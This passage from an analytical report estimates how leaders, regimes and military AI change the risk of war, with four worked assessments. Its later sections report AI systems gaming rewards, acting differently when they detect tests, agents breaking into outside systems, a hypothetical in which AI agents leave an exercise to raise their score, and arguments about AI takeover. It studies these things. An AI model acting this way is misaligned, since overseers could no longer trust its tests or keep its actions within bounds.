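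In the first group, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, while 11 percent strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. The result was weaker in the second group, perhaps because its members read milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

The members of parliament are the most relevant group, and their answers are the most puzzling. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. With 117 respondents and mixed results across the three groups, the evidence that automation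 helps a coercer is suggestive at best.

The story also made the threat unusually easy to believe by saying that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real target would wonder whether the leader had kept a hidden way to turn it off. Many leaders would want one, since without it they would lose control over the most important decision of their lives. Personalist rulers, who work hard to control everything, might be particularly reluctant to give up that control, although nobody could stop them if they chose to.

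A leader whose ordinary threats no longer convince anyone has more to gain from automation. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) found in a survey experiment that public opinion affects how people interpret a state's nuclear signals, particularly if the state is a democracy. It also found that people pay a lot of attention to the leader's psychology and ideology. If so, automation might appeal to a democratic leader whose voters oppose using nuclear weapons, or to any leader with a reputation for bluffing. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

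An automatic launch system might make a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system acting on the same data might have launched. Even a 1 percent chance of an accidental launch in each crisis would add up to an almost 10 percent chance of at least one over ten crises. Some of the coercive effect may come from this risk, because a target that fears an accident has a reason to give way.

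Similar threats are possible without nuclear weapons. A government could station autonomous drones at a border and announce that they will attack if the neighbour's army moves. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results may carry over to such cases but haven't tested this. The stakes would be lower, so a leader might be more willing to give up control, and the target more willing to defy the threat.

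Automated defences could also start a conflict that no leader chose. Erskine and Miller give two examples, autonomous vessels or aircraft that escalate by reacting to each other and automatic responses to cyber attacks. Dispute records would list the state whose machine acted first as the initiator. An assessor should keep this risk separate from the leader's own willingness to attack, because the risk depends on what the leader has delegated to machines and could be high even under a leader who is reluctant to fight.

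### Nuclear latency as a tested parallel

The closest substitute for statistics on AI is data on nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having one. Like AI, latency changed what leaders could do, and it has a longer record. Researchers usually count a state as latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel but has no bomb. Between 1939 and 2013, 31 states were latent at some point. Latency might embolden a leader because other states would hesitate to retaliate against a country that could respond by building a bomb.

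*When personalism matters* (2024) examined how often one state started a dispute with another from 1945 to 2000. For an average pair of states, latency raised the yearly chance of this from about 0.015 percent to 0.021 percent, an increase of 40 percent. The increase was larger for more personalist regimes, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero only for those that scored above about 0.66 on Weeks's personalism index. The pattern held when the study compared each pair only with itself over time. Personalist regimes were also more likely to pursue latency, with a chance of 9.9 percent compared with 5.3 percent for other regimes.

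If AI works in the same way, it would embolden rulers whom nobody can remove and have little effect on other leaders. That fits the arguments about subordinates and advice, which both suggest that AI would affect personalist rulers most. But the causation could also run the other way, since a ruler who already intends to confront his neighbours has a good reason to seek nuclear technology and to buy military AI.

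A separate study covered leaders up to 2004 and used Carter and Smith's hawkishness scores. In states without latency, hawks were somewhat more likely than doves to start disputes. In latent states, the researchers detected no difference, because latency was associated with more disputes under both kinds of leader. They had expected latency to embolden hawks more. They suggest that other states may be more careful around a hawk with latency, so he has fewer occasions to use force. A dove with latency may act more boldly, but other states may defer to him less.

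If the same holds for AI, a dove's record and background would become less reassuring once he has a powerful new capability, and an assessor shouldn't assume that AI and hawkishness multiply each other's effects. But there were few latent states, so the estimate for them is imprecise, and failing to detect a difference between hawks and doves doesn't show that none exists.

The two studies can both be right, because one concerns whether anybody can restrain the leader and the other concerns his personal inclination to use force. Together they suggest that the type of regime is the better guide to how a new capability will change a leader's behaviour.

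Nuclear latency is an imperfect parallel for military AI. Latency deters retaliation because the state might later build a bomb, whereas military AI helps a leader fight now and does little to protect him from nuclear retaliation. Latency also doesn't replace soldiers, officials or advisers, so the studies provide no evidence about those restraints. A state needs large, specialized facilities to become latent, but it can download an AI model or put a cheap computer in a drone. If many states acquire similar AI at once, each will gain less of the advantage over its neighbours that might embolden it.

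An assessor who needs a number could multiply a personalist ruler's yearly chance of starting a conflict by between 1 and 1.4 if he has good military AI that his forces can operate. For a ruler at 6.4 percent, that gives 6.4 to about 9 percent. The 1.4 is a guess by analogy with the average effect of latency, and the true effect could lie outside the range. For a democracy or a dictatorship with a strong elite, the evidence doesn't yet justify a multiplier above 1, except where a shortage of troops or the fear of casualties has visibly stopped the government from attacking before.

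## Combining the evidence in four worked assessments

The assessor now has separate numbers for the state's situation, the regime, the leader and his AI. Several of them overlap. A ruler who fought as a rebel, scores as a hawk and is accountable to nobody may have one underlying trait that is reflected in all three measures, so multiplying all the numbers together would exaggerate the risk.

### The procedure

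1. Choose a starting chance from the state's power, borders and recent disputes. This is about 4 percent a year for a middling state long at peace and about 12 percent for a major power or a state recently in a dispute.
2. Turn the chance into odds and multiply by a ratio for the regime.
3. Multiply by a ratio for the leader, which should usually be close to 1 and never outside 0.8 to 1.7.
4. Multiply by an assumed factor for AI's effect on the leader's willingness to fight, and repeat the calculation for factors of 1, 1.5 and 2.
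5. Turn the odds back into a chance, and multiply it by the chance that AI would do a substantial part of the military work.
6. Multiply by the harm that such a conflict would do on average.

The regime step estimates a strongman's yearly chance of starting a dispute from a democracy's, which is 4 percent in this example. A 4 percent chance equals odds of 4/96, or 0.0417. Multiplying by Weeks's main odds ratio of 2.3 gives odds of 0.0958, and dividing that by 1.0958 converts it back to a chance of 8.7 percent. The same calculation gives 5.1 percent with her stricter ratio of 1.3 and a little over 6 percent with the compromise ratio of 1.6.

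Working in odds matters more when the starting chance is high. If the starting chance is 12 percent, multiplying the odds by 2.3 raises it to 24 percent, while multiplying the chance directly would give 28 percent.

Applying ratios from pairs of states to a leader's yearly risk is still an approximation, and the two kinds of data can disagree. In *Checks and Balances*, Miles Williams tested Weeks's regime types on leader-years from 1945 to 1999. In the simple rates, bosses and strongmen started the most disputes, as Weeks would expect, but machines were in the middle with juntas rather than level with democracies. The 4 percent is also an average over all regimes, so treating it as the rate for a democracy slightly overstates the risk from personalist rulers.

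### Why a rebel past can't simply be multiplied in

People who come to power in personalist regimes tend to have already taken risks with violence, so the ratio for the regime includes part of the effect of a rebel past. Suppose that former rebels have an 8 percent chance of starting a dispute each year and other leaders have a 4 percent chance, whatever the regime. Suppose also that one in ten democratic leaders and one in two personalist rulers are former rebels. The average chance is then 4.4 percent in democracies and 6 percent in personalist regimes.

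In this example, personalist rule has no effect on the risk, but it appears to raise it by 36 percent. An assessor who starts at 4.4 percent, multiplies by 1.36 for the regime and then doubles the result for the leader's rebel past gets 12 percent instead of the correct 8 percent.

Some of the regime's effect probably comes from the lack of anyone to stop the ruler, so a rebel past may deserve a small additional adjustment, perhaps up to 1.2. The same caution applies to military rulers. In Williams's data, strongmen and heads of juntas tend to have high hawkishness scores, which is to be expected because the score relies heavily on military careers.

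Circumstances can get counted twice as well, because hawks tend to be in office when a crisis is already likely.

### Four invented leaders

**The former rebel** took the capital three years ago at the head of his own army. He controls the security forces and chooses every senior officer. His mid-sized state fought its neighbour over a border the year before he took power, so the starting chance is 12 percent. Because the fighting happened under his predecessor, it is evidence about the border rather than about him, and the full ratio of 1.6 for personalist rule applies. If he had started it himself, the 12 percent would already reflect his own aggression, and the full ratio would be too high. His rebel past gets a ratio of 1. He has bought armed drones abroad, but human pilots fly nearly all of them, so the chance that AI would do a substantial part of the work is 20 percent.

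**The party leader** heads one of the leading AI powers, and his senior colleagues could remove him. The starting chance is 12 percent because the state is a major power. Weeks's ratios for machine regimes are 0.6 and 0.8, and the higher one is safer here. Williams found that the chance of a dispute rose significantly with the leader's hawkishness in machine and boss regimes, but hawkishness made little or no difference in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes.

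That result is hard to weigh. The model doesn't control for borders or for being a major power, so the machines may look aggressive partly because they include the Soviet Union and China. Williams also warns that an analysis of pairs of states might give a different result. Still, the finding is a reason to distrust a very low score for this leader, and to look harder at his personal attitude to force than Weeks's theory suggests. As far as anyone can tell, his attitude is average, so his ratio is 1. His forces have excellent AI but have never used it in a war, so 70 percent is a reasonable guess for the AI share.

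**The elected hawk** governs another leading AI power. Her legislature has let several presidents order strikes without a vote. The starting chance is again 12 percent, and the regime ratio is 1. Her hawkishness score is about one standard deviation above average, which would justify a ratio of roughly 1.2.

Whether to apply the full 1.2 depends on whether weak checks leave a democratic hawk freer to act. In *Unchecked Interests*, hawkishness mattered less in more democratic states when Williams measured democracy with Polity, or with a combined index based partly on Polity, but not when he used the Varieties of Democracy measure. Williams suggests this is because Polity measures constraints on the executive, while the Varieties of Democracy measure focuses more on fair elections and free media. This leader's country has fair elections but a passive legislature, so the full 1.2 is defensible,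 though a ratio of 1 would be too. Her forces have used AI targeting in a recent war, so the AI share is 90 percent.

**The junta's chairman** answers to a council of generals who can replace him. A neighbour claims one of the country's provinces, but neither side has used force for years, so the starting chance is 8 percent, halfway between the usual figures. Kim's work suggests that military rule adds little to the risk once the estimate includes the territorial dispute, so the regime ratio is 1. The chairman is a career officer, as nearly all junta leaders are, so his background doesn't change the estimate further. His staff use downloaded models for planning and for guiding some drones, but they have few engineers, so the AI share is 40 percent.

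| | Former rebel | Party leader | Elected hawk | Junta's chairman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance a year | 12% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Regime ratio | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader ratio | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Chance of starting a conflict, AI factor 1 | 18% | 10% | 14% | 8% |
| With AI factor 1.5 | 25% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| With AI factor 2 | 30% | 18% | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI does a substantial part | 20% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
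| Chance of AI-enabled aggression or coercion, AI factor 1 | 4% | 7% | 13% | 3% |

The AI factor is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. The comparison with nuclear latency supports a factor of at most about 1.4, and only for personalist rulers whose forces can operate good AI. The factor of 2 shows what would happen if that comparison were badly wrong. Applying the same factor to all four leaders raises every estimate without changing their order. But a factor of 1.5 for the elected hawk and 1 for the former rebel would put her estimated chance of starting a conflict above his (20 percent against 18). An assessor who gives her a higher factor needs a reason specific to her, such as an operation her government cancelled because it expected to lose too many soldiers.

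The last row of the table uses a factor of 1. With a higher factor, the AI share should rise too, because a leader who starts a war only because he has good AI will almost certainly use it.

The state's situation affects these chances more than anything about the leaders. If the former rebel's country had been at peace for decades, his starting chance would be 4 percent, and the estimate for him would fall from 18 percent to about 6 percent, the lowest of the four.

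### From probability to harm

Wars differ far more in size than in probability. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts the median interstate war since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16.6 million. That is about 2,100 times the median, in a dataset of only 95 wars.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the sizes of the wars from 1823 to 2003 look like independent random draws from a power law. In a power law, the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), above some minimum size. If α is 1.5, for example, a war is still about a third as likely to exceed ten times a given size as it is to exceed that size.

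The average then depends heavily on the largest war that the assessor thinks possible. With α at 1.5, it is the square root of the product of the smallest and largest death tolls. If these are 8,000 and 16.6 million, the number killed in battle in the Second World War, the average is about 360,000. If a nuclear war could kill ten times as many, the average is about 1.2 million.

Suppose that 5 percent of the conflicts the four leaders start become wars, close to the historical share, and that an ordinary war kills 20,000 people. Their conflicts then kill an average of 1,000 people each. Suppose also that, for the two leading AI powers, one war in twenty grows into a war between great powers that kills 5 million. Their average war then kills 269,000 people (0.95 × 20,000 + 0.05 × 5,000,000), and their average conflict kills about 13,500.

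| Leader | Chance of starting any conflict | Chance of an AI-enabled one | Average deaths in each | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former rebel | 18% | 4% | 1,000 | about 35 |
| Elected hawk | 14% | 13% | 13,500 | about 1,700 |
| Party leader | 10% | 7% | 13,500 | about 900 |
| Junta's chairman | 8% | 3% | 1,000 | about 30 |

The former rebel is the most likely of the four to start a conflict, but his expected harm is about a fiftieth of the elected hawk's. This assumes his wars stay small, which would be wrong if his neighbour were allied with a great power. If his wars had the same one-in-twenty chance of growing, his expected harm would rise to about 500, still well below the figures for the two leading powers.

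Hawkishness should not be a factor in the harm step. As *Leaders and War* explains, Carter and Smith advise against using their score to predict how conflicts turn out, because countries may put hawks in charge once a serious war is under way.

Deaths are also a poor measure of coercion. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* warns researchers against studying only disputes in which soldiers died, because that would leave out the Berlin Blockade and the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, in which Czechoslovakia lost its fortified borderlands without a battle. An assessor mainly worried about threats should list separately what each leader could force a neighbour to give up. The party leader might come first on that list, since a powerful state can often get its way without fighting.

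### Which assumption moves the ranking most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the party leader, whose central estimate is about 900 deaths a year.

| Assumption | Range tried | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 4% to 12% | 300 to 900 |
| Regime ratio | 0.6 to 1.6 | 700 to 1,700 |
| Leader ratio | 0.8 to 1.7 | 750 to 1,500 |
| AI factor | 1 to 2 | 900 to 1,700 |
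| Chance that AI does a substantial part | 50% to 90% | 650 to 1,200 |
| Chance that a war grows into a great-power war | 1 in 200 to 1 in 10 | 150 to 1,800 |

The result varies about twelvefold with the chance of a great-power war, threefold with the starting chance, and less with the other inputs. The chance of a great-power war can also change which leader ranks first. If the party leader's most likely target has a nuclear-armed protector, and his wars therefore have a 1 in 10 chance of growing into a great-power war, his expected harm rises to about 1,800 deaths a year, slightly above the elected hawk's 1,700.

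This assumption also has the least evidence behind it. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* notes that there is no clear theory of why some wars become so much deadlier than others. Research on leaders can help predict who will start a dispute, but it is little help in predicting which dispute will become a catastrophe. So an assessor can be fairly confident that both leading powers rank above the other two states, but should not claim to know which of them ranks first.

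The regime ratio matters because the party leader's label may be out of date. If nobody can remove him any more, his chance of starting a conflict is 18 percent rather than 10. An assessor who thinks there is a one in four chance that nobody can remove him should use about 12 percent.

### Signs of a bad assessment

The arithmetic gives 17.9 percent for the former rebel, but that figure is more precise than the inputs justify. A low starting chance and Weeks's stricter ratio for strongmen would have given 5 percent. A high starting chance, her main ratio, 1.2 for the rebel past and 1.4 for AI would have given 35 percent. It is more accurate to put the chance between 5 and 35 percent a year, probably near 20. Even at 20 percent, he would more likely than not start nothing in a given year, so it would be wrong to treat him as certain to attack.

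The easiest way to find double counting is to ask what fact lies behind each adjustment. If a leader's military service lies behind the adjustments for his biography, his hawkishness score and the regime's label, the assessor should keep the adjustment with the best evidence and set the other two to 1.

Choosing traits to fit a disliked leader is harder to catch, because each choice can look reasonable. Suppose an assessor chooses five traits from a list of a dozen, and each multiplies the odds by 1.2. Together they multiply the odds by 2.5, which raises a 12 percent chance to 25 percent. Someone who likes the leader could choose five other traits that each divide the odds by 1.2, and arrive at 5 percent.

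The remedy is to fix the list of traits and their ratios before looking at the leader, then score several other leaders on the same list, including an ally and the assessor's own head of government. It also helps to write down beforehand which facts would lower the estimate. The harm figures also need to be set in advance, because anyone who dislikes the ranking can reverse it by changing one guess about great-power war.

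## Comparing aggressive leaders with structural pressures and misaligned AI as sources of danger

In the worked assessments, expected harm depended most on the chance that a war would escalate into one between great powers. Research on leaders can barely predict that chance, and rivalry between states and the behaviour of AI systems may affect it more than any leader's character does. An assessor who ignored rivalry and AI behaviour could rank the four leaders correctly and still misjudge where most of the danger comes from.

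### Risks from structure

People often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, and they add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes everyone's situation. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that armies had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which may have pushed governments into a war that began largely from defensive decisions. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much they contributed to the war.

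AI could put similar pressure on nuclear powers. If better sensors and data analysis let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state might fear losing these weapons and escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. This could happen even if neither state used AI in the fighting.

Competition can also make AI systems less safe. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

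Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than what set the snow moving. Evidence on leaders gives this assumption mixed support. Jones and Olken detected no effect of a leader's death on whether a new war began, but Bertoli and colleagues found that who won a close election affected how aggressive a state became.

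### Why states fight when both lose by it

War takes lives and money, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational governments may still fail to reach one. His account is now the standard bargaining theory of war.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70.

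One obstacle to a peaceful settlement is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 60, and no split can satisfy both. AI may well make such overconfidence more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

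The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose B would win half the time today, but A's AI will give A a 90 percent chance next year. B can get 40 by fighting now (50 − 10). Next year B would get nothing by fighting (10 − 10) and A would get 80, so B could expect a settlement worth at most 20. A could promise B 45, which would leave both better off than a war today, but A would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, so B may attack now.

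These calculations don't depend on a cruel or reckless leader, but a leader's personal interests can change them. Suppose that in the first example a war would help A's ruler stay in power, so that he personally gains 10 from it instead of losing 10. War is then worth 70 to him, which is also the most that B would give up, so almost any misjudgement will lead to fighting.

### Fear of a rival's lead

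The commitment problem is most severe if AI can give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that lets it dominate its rivals indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that a lead of a few months could be enough. If AI progress suddenly sped up, those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones.

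A government that expected AI to make its rival much more powerful might attack before that happened. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have fought preventive wars over such fears. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyber attacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over computing that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Taiwan makes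 a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race also raises the stakes of the already dangerous dispute over the island.

The first of these reassurances looks weaker than it used to. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI as capable as people across most tasks, and Donald Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins.

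Fearon himself doubts the lead would be decisive. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to protect a country's cities reliably from nuclear attack. The weaker state could use missiles, smuggle weapons into cities in advance or find other countermeasures. Invading that state would therefore remain extremely dangerous, however good the attacker's drones were.

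In the example above, a 10-point cost of war made attacking today worth 40 to B. If nuclear retaliation raised that cost to 60, attacking would be worth −10, and B would do better to wait. Fearon's argument is a strong reason to doubt that a nuclear power would start a calculated preventive war against another. It is less reassuring about a crisis, because a government may still act on a mistaken belief that its missiles are about to become useless. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that current approaches to AI are likely to lead by default to an international crisis or worse.

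The state in the lead could try to calm its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest point out that the gains from breaking the promise could be larger than any penalty, and that the people in charge, or their aims, could change. Even if a cautious president makes the promise sincerely, her rivals' fear may depend partly on the most aggressive person who could plausibly succeed her. Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

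### Racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models competition over superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and being the only one to hold back at 0. It does better by racing if it thinks the chance that the other side will race is above 1 in 3. Two cautious leaders could therefore end up racing only because each suspects the other will.

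If one leader wants supremacy so much that he values racing alone at 5, he will race no matter what he expects the other side to do, and a rival who realizes this will race too. An outsider would see two governments racing in both cases, but in this one, the cause is one leader's ambition.

*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that racing is self-defeating, because AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments will race even when they share the risk of catastrophe, and will cut safety standards to do so, because coming second looks so bad. Both analyses depend on AI giving a decisive advantage, which Fearon disputes.

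It is also uncertain whether today's competition is an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues cite Paul Scharre, a specialist on military AI, who argues that spending on military AI is growing far more slowly than spending did in real arms races. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears intent on racing to superintelligence. Past arms races were associated with a markedly higher chance of war mainly when the states were already rivals, as the United States and China are. The danger also depends on the weapons, because technology that favours the defender tends to make war less attractive. In Ukraine, for example, cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive.

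### Wars among smaller powers

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars that start elsewhere, including civil and proxy wars, might be nearly as important a source of catastrophe. They examine whether such wars make great-power war, mass-casualty terrorism and loss of control over AI more likely.

For great-power war, their main model multiplies four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often that creates serious pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. They don't put numbers on these, so the numbers in this example are invented. If great powers take opposite sides in a quarter of smaller wars, a tenth of those wars create serious pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm the crisis fail a tenth of the time, then 1 smaller war in 400 leads to a great-power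 war. If AI-generated disinformation and faster weapons doubled that failure rate, the figure would be 1 in 200.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk of escalation may be substantial even though none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. They say crisis management succeeded, sometimes barely. From 1977 to 1984, American warning systems produced nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week. A study they cite found that great powers' commitments to defend an ally failed to prevent escalation in 41 percent of 58 cases. The record is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. If there were 40 proxy wars, a 7 percent chance of escalation in each would still leave about a 1 in 20 chance that none escalated.

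Smaller wars also speed up the development of military AI. A Ukrainian system that scans drone footage flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons and parts. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that wars spread AI weapons in this way, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely.

Besides creating pressure to field AI too early, war could make loss of control more likely in two ways. A government exhausted by a long war might let AI take over work that officials used to supervise, and a misbehaving system is hard to notice or shut down in a war zone. But commanders might also become more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon is a liability in battle.

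These judgements are about direction, not size. Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the risk of a war that begins between great powers, so they can't compare the two risks. Some of their pathways also share causes, which could lead to double counting. Their work mainly gives assessors a reason to check who would support each side in a small war.

### The evidence on misaligned AI

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results that look right. A system can learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they can, so good test results are weaker evidence than they appear. Almost any aim is easier for a system to achieve if it has more resources and isn't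 switched off. A very capable system could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

The best current evidence of danger from misaligned AI comes from incidents in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate security incident that month. Rendall and colleagues cite both as evidence that, to get a reward, AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

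These cases are good evidence that capable agents can do real damage outside a test while pursuing a narrow aim, but much weaker evidence that AI systems seek lasting power. Researchers disagree about that larger danger. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large threat to humanity's survival or that it posed none. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people are more likely than AI to cause a nuclear war in the near future.

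People could also lose control without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human work and judgement, voters and consumers could slowly lose influence over governments and the economy. This danger is as much structural as technical, because each step might look sensible to whoever takes it.

### The same questions for all three accounts

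| | Leader-centred account | Structural account | Misalignment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | A ruler who chooses to attack or threaten | Rivalry and shifting power, acting on ordinary leaders | AI systems pursuing aims nobody intended |
| What happens under a cautious leader? | The danger falls a great deal | The danger falls only a little | The danger falls only if the leader is also cautious about AI |
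| What are the early signs? | The leader replaces independent commanders and stakes his position on a foreign dispute | Both sides shorten safety testing, hide computing capacity and talk of a closing window | Systems break rules in tests or behave differently when watched |
| What would count against it? | Changes of leader make no difference to aggression | The risk changes sharply with a new leader while the balance of power stays the same | More capable systems break rules less often, even when they can't tell they are in a test |

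The last row shows that some of these accounts are easier to test than others. Researchers have already used close elections to test the leader-centred account. No state has had a decisive lead in AI, so nobody can test the structural account in a similar way, and the lack of a preventive attack so far is weak evidence against it. The misalignment account is difficult to test because a system that recognizes tests may behave well only in them.

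### One crisis told three ways

Suppose the elected hawk and the party leader from the worked assessments govern rival AI powers. The hawk's government announces that its newest system can do most AI research without human help. Four days later, somebody breaks into the computers of the party leader's missile-warning network. The next morning, his navy blockades an island whose factories supply her country with advanced chips.

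In a version centred on the leader, he has wanted the island for years and has spent the past two replacing admirals who objected. The break-in is spying of a kind both countries tolerate every month, but he uses it as a pretext. A more cautious colleague in his place would have repaired the network and sent a protest.

In a version where the danger comes from structural pressures, he has no particular interest in the island. His advisers tell him that her country may be able to dictate terms within a year. She sincerely offers to guarantee his country's security, but she faces an election in the spring and can't commit her successor to the guarantee. He blockades the island to slow her AI programme while he still can. His likely replacements would have heard the same advice and probably done the same.

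In a misalignment version, neither government ordered the break-in. Her military's AI agents were competing in an exercise and went outside it to improve their score. His warning software, which its developers had penalized heavily for missing attacks, indicates with high confidence that an attack is coming. She truthfully denies that her government ordered the break-in, but he doesn't believe her and blockades the island to show that he is ready to fight.

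Researchers would probably record every version as a dispute that the leader's state initiated, because the standard codes include blockades but not cyber attacks. A dataset full of such crises would seem to support the leader-centred account even if the leaders' characters had nothing to do with most of them. To tell the versions apart, an investigator would need the minutes of the leader's meetings, the logs of both countries' AI systems, and the date his navy first drew up plans for the blockade.

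### How the dangers combine

Real crises would probably mix these causes. A personalist ruler in a race has rivals pushing him to field AI quickly and few subordinates who dare to tell him it isn't ready. The engineers at Uber gave up a safety feature to please one executive, and officers whose careers or lives depend on a ruler would find it harder to refuse. Even if the ruler's recklessness and the pressure of rivalry led to the deployment, the harm could still come from an AI system doing something that nobody wanted.

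Rivalry can also change who rules. Jeff Carter found that doves tend to lose office when a crisis is likely. If he is right, a long AI race might bring hawks to power in both countries. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that smaller wars could have a similar effect if they leave behind more personalist regimes, which AI surveillance might then help keep in power.

A misaligned AI adviser could mislead a cautious leader as easily as an aggressive one, since caution offers little protection against false information about an attack. Officials who are free to challenge the system's conclusions would offer better protection.

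### Whether a human seizure of power would be worse

In the most extreme scenarios, an aggressive leader or a misaligned AI system takes over the world. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that takeover by a person could be worse. He reasons that evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness in people, while AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor their systems far more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

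Davidson argues that we should compare the kinds of human and AI that would seize power, since neither would be typical. An AI that seized power would have escaped its developers' control, which suggests that their training had at least partly failed. But they might have given it fairly decent values and failed only to make it accept human authority. A person who seized power would be more likely than most people to have dark traits, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a person would.

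He acknowledges an important objection, that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and such a system might use its power for something of no value to people. He still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

Some commenters on the LessWrong post *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover* argue that people could recover more easily from human rule than from an AI takeover. A dictator can die or change his mind, and he has a reason to keep other people alive because most of what he wants involves them, whereas human extinction would be permanent. Others reply that a dictator with superintelligent AI might avoid death and replace his subjects with machines whose company he preferred.

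Another reply is that an AI's good behaviour in training is little evidence of its aims, because a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it could take over, whatever its aims. On this view, whether an AI takeover would be worse than a human dictatorship depends on how hard it is to give AI the intended aims. If it is easy, an AI that took over might be kinder than a human dictator, but if it is hard, the AI would probably have aims unrelated to human welfare, and everyone might die.

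This last reply seems the strongest, because Davidson's optimism relies heavily on how today's systems behave. The two dangers are also linked, because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him. Progress in making AI obedient would therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but could increase the risk of a human one. The argument is about which outcome would be worse and doesn't estimate how likely either is.

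### What research on leaders can settle

Research on leaders finds that going from the most dovish leader to the most hawkish about doubles a state's yearly chance of starting an ordinary dispute, while the state's power and recent disputes can triple it. This rough comparison suggests that leaders matter, but their circumstances probably matter at least as much.

The same research can't detect a pressure that affects every leader at once. Suppose an AI race doubled everyone's risk, so that the dove's yearly chance of starting a conflict rose from 3 to 6 percent and the hawk's from 6 to 12. The hawk would still be twice as likely as the dove to start one, so a study comparing the two would not reveal the increase. Research on leaders is even less informative about misaligned AI, because none of the leaders in the data had AI agents that could act on their own.

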